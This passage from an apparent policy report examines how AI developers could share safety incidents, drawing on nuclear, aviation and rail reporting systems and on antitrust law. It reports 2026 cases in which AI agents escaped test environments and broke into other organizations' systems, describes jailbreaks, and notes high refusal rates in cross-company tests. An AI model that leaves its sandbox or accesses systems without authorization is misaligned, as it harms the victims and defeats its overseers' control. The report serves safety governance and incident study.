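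They also classified 232 fixes that railroads had made in response to reports. About 44% were administrative, such as a revised procedure, and about 16% were engineering changes. Administrative changes are often quicker and easier, and review teams frequently lacked the authority or money to do more.

Confidentiality made the system slow. NASA held each report for at least 30 days so that a railroad couldn't easily work out who had sent it, and processing could take 90 days. NASA has since added a warning for urgent hazards that takes up to five days. When a report lacks detail, NASA telephones the sender, but only 50 to 60% of these calls succeed, partly because employees don't recognize the number.

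Railroads have learned some lessons from each other. One railroad turned its close-call reports into exercises in which crews act out the event and discuss what they would do, and other railroads adopted the method with the regulator's help.

In March 2023 all of the largest freight railroads, known as Class I, committed to joining the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at one of them, limited to engineers and conductors at three terminals for 12 months, later extended to about 18. Members of the review teams reported that employees didn't trust the system. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so employees had some reason to expect it to drop this one too.

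Lessons at this railroad weren't shared even between terminals. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked whether other terminals had the same problem, the team agreed they probably did, but it had not proposed a wider correction. The terminals belonged to the same company, so they had no competitive reason to withhold information from one another.

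### Which missing condition explains the weak cases?

| | What it copied | What it left out | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | Common standards, audits, incident data | Independence from the lobby group; compulsory membership | Safer operations, but little sign of companies working together |
| Chemicals | Common codes, workshops, peer pressure | Outside checks and penalties, at first | Members cut emissions no faster than non-members |
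| Medicine | Confidential reports, intermediaries, legal protection | A national pool that hospitals trust and find useful | Most participating hospitals are satisfied; little national learning |
| Railways | NASA as intermediary, joint review teams | Reliable tracking of fixes and sharing between sites | Fewer derailments at one early site; no consistent effect on accidents |

Of the eight conditions for sharing, a lack of shared fate explains the least about why other industries had trouble copying these systems. The chemical industry had plenty of shared fate, which was enough to make companies join but not to make them improve. Legal protection was not enough for hospitals, and the railroads had trouble even with NASA as the intermediary.

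For oil and chemicals, the best explanation is that no regulator backed the industry's program. Both industries had regulators, but the regulators' powers were not tied to membership in the programs. A chemical company could ignore Responsible Care's codes without breaking the law, and an oil company can work in the Gulf without belonging to the Center for Offshore Safety. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, INPO got what it wanted after the NRC had closed the plant.

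This explanation fits medicine less well. Hospitals already feared the government, and threatening to punish those that withheld reports might have led their staff to record fewer mistakes. ASIAS is voluntary too, but it gives airlines benchmarks they can act on, while hospitals get back national trends they can rarely use. Medicine therefore lacks a national intermediary that hospitals trust and a standard way of counting events.

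The freight railroads have had less time than the five years the regulator gave its original demonstration. It ran that long because trust takes time to build, and employees need to see that colleagues who report are not disciplined. A trial of 12 or 18 months is too short to show whether the largest railroads can make the system work.

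## What safety information do AI developers share now?

Frontier AI developers have one working channel for telling their rivals about safety problems, the Frontier Model Forum. Two more were under development in 2026. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a draft scheme for reporting incidents with AI agents. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

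| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Agreement signed March 2025 | Draft, August 2026 | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Who reports | Six member companies | Any organization that joins | Frontier developers; membership undecided |
| What | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Agent incidents and some near misses | Safety and security incidents |
| To whom | Other members | The exchange, and anyone affected | Not announced |
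| Protection | Confidentiality and limits on use | Confidential first report, but no safe harbor | Not announced |
| What comes out | Fixes at member companies, some shared guidance | Public reports and recommended safeguards | Common standards and certified auditors |

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. Its staff then needed about a year with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what companies could tell each other and how to protect the companies legally, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement in March 2025. xAI, which also trains frontier models, and the Chinese developers are not taking part.

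Members share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that someone could exploit in a model. An example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal, manipulate or gain unauthorized access to a model, and the people behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

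A company that receives this information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. It could use a rival's list of jailbreaks to train its own model to resist them, but using the list in a sales pitch would break the agreement. ASIAS puts a similar limit on airlines.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a student or a weapons maker might ask. Before the agreement, the Forum had already alerted researchers at other members when Anthropic published new jailbreaks or OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

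Outsiders can't tell how much this has achieved. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how companies had carried out and used the agreement. The Forum has since written that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it has not described any or published the number of exchanges. Airlines also keep their pooled data confidential, but CAST publishes the safety changes that result.

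The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions would probably not qualify. Its categories also focus more on what models can do and who might attack them than on mistakes by the people who build and test them. If engineers accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet and a model used the connection to enter another company's system, the model's hacking ability would be a capability of concern. The engineers' mistake would be harder to classify, because the agreement defines vulnerabilities as flaws that compromise the model. A broad reading of "weaknesses" might cover the mistake, and members may well read the term that way in private.

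The Forum told the NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. In a brief published two days earlier, it wrote that near misses and early warning signs are generally better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports. Near misses are not one of the categories in the Forum's own agreement, though it would be a natural place for such information.

### Two rivals test each other's models

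OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged safety information more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results in August.

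Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often but got more answers wrong.

The exercise resembled an INPO evaluation in that the evaluators did the same work at another company and knew where to look. But INPO's teams spend their visits watching how people run a plant, while OpenAI and Anthropic tested finished, publicly available models. The tests did not cover how the other company trained its models, kept its test environments closed or responded to warnings. That made the exercise easier to agree to and the results easier to publish, but it would not have revealed the kind of mistake that caused trouble a year later.

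### Agents that left their test environments

Developers test their models' hacking ability on practice targets in environments that are supposed to be sealed off. In 2026, models from several companies got out of such environments and entered real systems belonging to others.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which Cybersecurity Dive reported was one of several organizations they hacked. According to a reader's comment by Justin Philip Flores under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed it on July 21. Meta had reported its own incident by early August. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super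 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Flores writes that Anthropic had not been searching its own logs for such cases until OpenAI made its disclosure. If so, this is the clearest example so far of one AI company learning from another's accident, since OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for the same problem and find it. In 1974, by contrast, United's pilots learned about the danger near Dulles but TWA's did not. The lesson apparently reached Anthropic through a public announcement, which OpenAI made after the victim had already noticed the attack. A company would be under much less pressure to announce that its agent had entered a system if nobody had noticed.

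Flores also recounts an earlier case from China, which shows that a lesson can be overlooked even when nobody hides it. A firewall caught an agent that Alibaba was training. The team at first took this for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's records with the training records. Alibaba described the incident as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and months passed before the press noticed it. Engineers at other companies could have read the paper, but nobody had the job of finding the anecdote and sending it to them. INPO finds and distributes such lessons for US nuclear plants.

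### What companies must report

Two laws might have brought the Hugging Face incident to the attention of officials. GovAI reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The law requires developers to report only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and those in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer therefore does not always have to tell the state when its agent breaks into a company's computers.

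OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation of what had gone wrong or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. OpenAI and others voluntarily investigated some of the year's incidents. GovAI says that those investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open.

GovAI also points out how the public came to know of these incidents. The news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. It recommends that governments:

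- make companies report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of the serious cases;
- specify which records developers must keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- try out safe harbors, so that companies report early and candidly;
- check that developers fix the failures, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

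The Forum disagrees with GovAI about near misses. It fears that broad reporting duties would obscure the important cases among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. Both concerns are reasonable, but the nuclear industry dealt with the first. In the early 1980s, US plants were sending the NRC almost 5,000 mandatory reports a year, and INPO's engineers sorted through them so that each utility had to study only a few. AI developers have no such body, so under a broad duty to report, important cases might go unnoticed, as the Forum fears.

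A weakness of voluntary sharing is that outsiders learn only about the incidents someone chose to disclose. Several companies disclosed incidents in 2026, which is encouraging, but outsiders cannot tell whether these were most of the companies' incidents or only a few.

Britain may also move toward mandatory incident reporting. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed the lack of such a requirement among ten gaps in AI regulation, after noting that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

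### The SAFE draft

Within three weeks of the intrusion at Hugging Face, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies with more than 120 members, proposed a scheme for reporting this kind of incident. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft, which the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, published for comment on August 4. The foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), argues that companies now investigate AI security incidents internally and do not share what they learn.

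Developers, companies that use AI agents, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers could all take part. Governments could observe but would have no control. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization;
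- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Members would also report certain near misses, probably including cases where an agent reached the internet from a test environment but was stopped before it entered anyone's system.

Members must report an incident regardless of intent. If an agent, or the people running it, thought a real target was part of the exercise, the draft reported by Axios lets that mistake help explain the incident but still requires the member to report it. Other cases are harder to classify. For example, the model that filed visa applications on the State Department's website used a public form, and members could disagree about whether that counts as unauthorized access.

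The draft sets a deadline for each stage. The last column shows what the deadlines would have been for the Hugging Face incident if the scheme had applied, counted from July 16, when the company detected the intrusion.

| Step | Deadline | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organization | As soon as possible | July 16 |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | July 19 |
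| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | July 22 |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | August 15 |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | October 14 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, a day before its confidential report would have been due under SAFE, so SAFE would not have brought the first news any sooner. It would have helped later, by requiring OpenAI to give the other members a factual account and then an update on its repairs. Reporting in stages also addresses one of the Forum's objections to reporting rules, that short deadlines often assume a company already understands the cause. A company would have four business days to report what it knows and considerably longer to explain the incident.

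Members would also keep detailed evidence, including the instructions an agent received, each step it took, the tools it used, and the accounts and permissions it had. SAFE's reviewers would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. They might publish tests, software settings or rules for detecting an attack, which other companies could use directly. A software company could adopt some of these fixes in an afternoon, whereas an airline that learns about a risky landing approach has to retrain its pilots.

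### How much does SAFE resemble NASA's system?

SAFE's supporters compare it with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots send confidential reports. ASRS takes reports of hazards and near misses, not accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analyzing and responding to flight accidents. Much of what SAFE would collect, such as a break-in at another company, is closer to an accident than to a near miss.

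Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's model, and compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder. The harness is the software that gives an agent its instructions and carries out its actions, so it can record everything the agent does. Boitano wants security experts to study those recordings after an incident. This is a good idea, but it describes an accident investigation. NASA's ASRS relies on voluntary written reports, and its staff don't analyze aircraft recordings. Airlines study their recordings in separate programs, and the NTSB reads the recorders after a crash.

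The difference affects who controls the evidence. The NTSB is independent of the airline and has legal authority to examine the wreckage and recorders, while SAFE would be a voluntary exchange whose members preserve the evidence from their own incidents. A developer might be more reluctant to share an agent's records than an airline is to share an aircraft's speed and height, because those records may reveal how the developer builds and instructs its products.

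SAFE also has no safe harbor, the protection that encourages pilots to report to NASA. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as leaving regulators and affected parties with their legal rights, and points out that a lawyer suing a member company could demand the same records it had preserved for SAFE. Airlines face a similar risk in court, but the FAA has promised not to use most reports against them. A SAFE member would have no such promise from any regulator, and might have to publish a report under its own name 30 days after an incident.

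The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because security teams already exchange information about attacks. Julien Soriano, who is also a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios there had been very little pushback. This is weak evidence, because he spoke a week after the draft came out, before anyone had to report anything. Sharing news of an attack is also easier than reporting that one's own product carried it out. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that led to the proposal, were not members of the alliance in August.

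In *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official and a pilot, compares SAFE with NASA's reporting system, which he once used to report himself for clipping a corner of restricted airspace. He thought he had permission to enter because another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He was willing to report the mistake because the report went to a public body that could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the result. SAFE would be run by its participating organizations, and Accascina found no international public institution in the draft. He suggests keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, as NASA does through its database and bulletins. Otherwise, developers outside the exchange would keep making mistakes that its members already understood.

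In his comment, Flores objected that outsiders usually can't see what a company's agents are doing, whereas controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escaped agents. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none existed. This is true, but it doesn't answer the first objection, because the record would contain only what companies chose to put in it.

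A smaller project, FLARE-AI, lets anyone report flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July and described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It is meant to send each report to every organization that needs it, because a flaw may affect many companies' models while the person who finds it tells only one of them. FLARE-AI resembles ASRS more than SAFE does in that an individual can file a report without an employer's involvement. At its release it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports.

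### SAFA and the White House accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were forming the organization without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

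SAFA would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, and spell out how companies should keep the safety promises they have already made, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed summary of The Information's report. The available accounts do not explain who would receive the incident reports. If the reports went no further than SAFA or a government, developers would not learn from each other's incidents the way airlines and nuclear operators do. If SAFA analyzed the reports and sent the results to its members, it could do for AI developers roughly what INPO does for nuclear plants.

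SAFA's powers are also undecided. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to a federal agency and can fine US brokers or expel them from the business. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

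The planners had also not settled who would belong. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, though the standards could later apply to any developer with a sufficiently capable model. Leaving out Meta would be a considerable gap, since it had disclosed an incident of its own in August. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA's standards would keep smaller competitors out. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organization.

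On September 29, five days after the report about SAFA, Zuckerberg, Huang and executives of the other four companies signed the White House accord. Under the two-page document, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee the results.

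Almost all of this information stays inside the company. The auditors report to the company's own board, and a developer could follow every step without telling a rival about a near miss. However, the companies do promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Those meetings could let them exchange lessons, much as InfoShare does for airlines, but the accord does not require companies to share their incidents there.

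The accord also creates no legal obligations. Mascellino reported that it leaves open whether governments should later turn its measures into law, but that the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

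These American arrangements give other governments little role. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards that give people the confidence to use it. She added that no country can deal with AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). An agent that escapes from a test in California can enter a computer in Singapore as easily as one nearby, but neither the Forum's agreement nor the accord would give the people responsible for that computer a right to a report.

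## Does competition law stop AI developers from sharing safety information?

US competition (antitrust) law probably doesn't stop AI developers from telling each other about jailbreaks, escaped agents or failed safeguards, though it could well stop them from agreeing to slow development. In the fall of 2026, people argued about the two issues together, which made the law seem to restrict sharing more than it does.

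The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal in themselves, so companies can't defend them by showing that their prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of information, by the "rule of reason". They ask whether the agreement harms competition and, if so, whether it helps competition enough to outweigh the harm.

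Two bakeries can warn each other about an oven that catches fire without harming their customers. If they tell each other next week's prices, customers may pay more, even if neither promised to match the other. If they agree to bake fewer loaves, their reasons are unlikely to matter in court.

Airlines have exchanged both harmless and anticompetitive information. In 1992 the Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the company that published their fares. The Department alleged that the airlines were using the shared fare database to announce increases in advance, see whether rivals matched them, and withdraw them if rivals didn't. The airlines settled. ASIAS pools safety data from some of the same companies, but an airline can't raise fares by learning how often other crews make unstable approaches.

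### From a jailbreak to a slowdown

The ratings in this table are judgments.

| Act | Example | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Sending rivals a list of jailbreaks | Rule of reason, with little effect on competition | Low |
| Sharing incident lessons | Explaining how an agent got out of a test environment | Rule of reason; depends on what else the account reveals | Low, if it leaves out commercial plans |
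| Agreeing on a common safety standard | Requiring the same tests before any release | Rule of reason; depends on who writes the standard and whom it shuts out | Moderate |
| Agreeing to slow development | Releasing more capable models less often | Possibly illegal in itself, as a limit on output | High |

Sharing lessons from incidents carries more antitrust risk than sharing jailbreaks because a report of an incident can reveal what a company is about to sell. If the agent that escaped was an unreleased model, rivals might learn from a full report how capable it is and when its training will finish. Courts worry more about such disclosures when a market has only a few large companies, as frontier AI does. The sender can usually leave those details out, since engineers at other companies don't need them to understand how the agent escaped.

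A conversation about an incident can also turn into an agreement. If one developer warns another about a flaw in a test environment that both use, and the second postpones a release by a month to check its own systems, the second has made that decision alone. But if the first developer offers to hold back its model for as long as the second does, the two are negotiating over output.

Common standards are riskier because companies have used safety as a pretext for keeping out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law for how they had influenced the vote.

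The courts have also rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, because it thought price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an industry can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing each other is dangerous would face much the same objection.

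In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of something close to the noncompetition norm, an agreement not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had shared patents on the equipment, but the government alleged that they had also agreed on when to install it, so that no company would get ahead. They settled without admitting this. The norm is legally safe when it means that companies share what they learn, but not when it means that nobody may introduce a safer product before the others are ready.

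### How ASIAS, CAST and INPO avoid the problem

The statutes that protect aviation safety data, sections 40123 and 44735, restrict disclosure but don't exempt anyone from antitrust law. The Department of Transportation can give airlines antitrust immunity for alliances on international routes, but that power concerns commercial cooperation. The Atomic Energy Act expressly leaves the antitrust laws in force for nuclear companies. INPO, ASIAS and CAST therefore appear to comply with antitrust law by limiting what members exchange and how they use it.

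Both ASIAS and INPO ban commercial use of what members share, and INPO's members can withhold cost and marketing data. Such data is the most likely to cause antitrust trouble if shared, and safety engineers lose little by leaving it out.

De-identification helps too, because ASIAS members can't use the pooled data to track a particular rival's operations. INPO's event reports do name the plant, but a report about a stuck valve reveals little about the utility's planned electricity prices. Removing names would help AI developers less, because the Frontier Model Forum has six member companies, and they could often guess whose model had escaped in a reported incident.

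The FAA takes part in CAST and helps oversee ASIAS. An official at a meeting can notice if the conversation turns to fares, or later testify that fares weren't discussed. But the official's presence doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have had no immunity for fixing prices even if government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

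Members of CAST and INPO also agree on common safety measures, which is riskier under competition law than exchanging information. An airline remains free to do more than CAST asks. INPO has more power over its members, because a utility could lose so much by leaving. An organization with that much power over AI developers, which SAFA might become, would need fair rules for admitting and expelling members, especially if the companies running it competed with those it judged.

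### The exemption request and the lawsuit

The 2026 dispute began on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least permit them through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

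Amodei's proposal can cover very different safety conversations, from engineers comparing failed safeguards to chief executives deciding how fast to train the next model. Most of the public argument concerned conversations between executives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations.

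On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He reasoned that regulations would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, while the exemption would let the established companies cooperate. He also thought this could reduce real competition between model developers, whose rivalry he had called "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

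In October the administration used the phrase "moat-digging" to mean that the companies wanted to protect their position from challengers. But Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

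On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They say subscribers would then get less for their money than competition would have given them. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

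The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Three executives praising a rival's essay on the same day is some evidence of one, but they may have had the same opinion, and the law generally allows companies to lobby the government together. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. The accounts of the complaint mention no objection to exchanging jailbreaks or incident reports. The suit could still discourage sharing if cautious lawyers start preventing engineers at rival companies from talking to each other.

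### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". In a September 13 blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he did not dispute that AI needs guardrails. His objection was about who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, but he has a point about standards. Suppose a standard requires an audit that costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, and a company with $200 million would spend 10%. The large companies could believe the audit is necessary and still gain from requiring it.

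Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao also distrust the request. They call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The objection is weaker against sharing. A smaller company loses nothing when Google tells OpenAI how to stop an agent from escaping, unless the large companies keep the fix to themselves and advertise that their products are safer. The Forum's agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security, but a smaller company such as Cohere still doesn't get the fix. Publishing the lessons, as CAST does with its safety enhancements, would answer most of this complaint. Some jailbreaks are too dangerous to publish before companies have fixed them, so an exchange might need to admit smaller developers or send them warnings directly.

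### Exemption, guidance or neither?

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed antitrust experts on whether companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One thought developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation. Another doubted that the current agencies would handle guidance well.

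The experts disagreed more sharply about how to justify cooperation. One would leave it to the rule of reason. Another objected that agencies and courts would end up weighing lost competition against safety, which the Professional Engineers case arguably forbids and which they aren't qualified to do. This is a serious problem for an agreed slowdown, but it hardly arises for a jailbreak report, because sharing one does little to reduce competition.

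Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Three existing legal routes are relevant to sharing safety information.

**Review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks and other security threats. The exchange excluded prices and companies' future commercial plans. A letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind, but it would reassure a company's lawyers. One of the Chamber's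 experts stressed that replies need to be prompt.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the antitrust agencies within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who later sues them over the notified activities can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. The act covers exchanges of research information, so joint work on defenses against jailbreaks would probably qualify, but an exchange that only passed on incident reports is less certain to. The act generally doesn't cover restrictions on members' other research, so it is a poor basis for an agreement to slow AI development.

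**Cyber threat sharing.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats and defenses for security purposes. Information about an AI agent breaking into another company's computers fits this exemption well, but information about a model giving advice on making a biological weapon probably doesn't. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025 and revived it that November for a limited time, so companies have to check that it is still in force before relying on it. Even without the law, properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC.

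The argument for more guidance is that the existing legal routes for sharing leave gaps. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them at the time. A lawyer can be fairly confident that sharing a software flaw is lawful, but less so about sharing a near miss involving an unreleased model. New guidance could list which details to leave out, and the agencies could revise it more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

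AI developers do not appear to need an exemption from competition law just to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks without a special exemption for AI safety, though the legal work took them a year. A review letter covering lessons from incidents could spare the next group some of that work. The companies would do better to request the letter separately from any request to slow development, because officials who distrust a slowdown might otherwise reject both.

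## Which conditions behind the norm hold for AI developers?

Competition law lets AI developers share most safety lessons, but they also need reasons to do so. Their technology is similar enough that they can learn from one another's mistakes. However, they have no strong regulator, little legal protection and no agreed way of counting near misses.

People who work on AI security want more sharing anyway. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It describes lessons about AI failures and attacks as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

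### What earlier comparisons found

Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, looked to aviation for lessons in AI safety and found little sign that competition was making aviation companies careless in adopting AI. But an airline can't carry passengers on a new system until a regulator has certified it, while American developers can release a model without such approval. Like the studies of nuclear plants in competitive markets, Hunt's work is evidence about competition under a strong regulator.

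Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these they developed five recommendations for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary programs can use companies' expertise to reduce AI risks without overburdening the companies.

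Nobody has separated what CAST and INPO achieved from what the regulators behind them achieved, which weakens this argument. The chemical industry's voluntary program had no such backing, and it did not make its members improve faster. Simpson and colleagues can reply that they also address regulators, so their case doesn't depend on companies acting alone. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement two months after Simpson and colleagues published, so the companies were willing to take at least one voluntary step.

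The most detailed comparison is *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). It reviews incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes each system on seven dimensions. The table uses the same dimensions to describe ASIAS and INPO's system for sharing events.

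| Dimension | ASIAS | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, with some accountability through grades |
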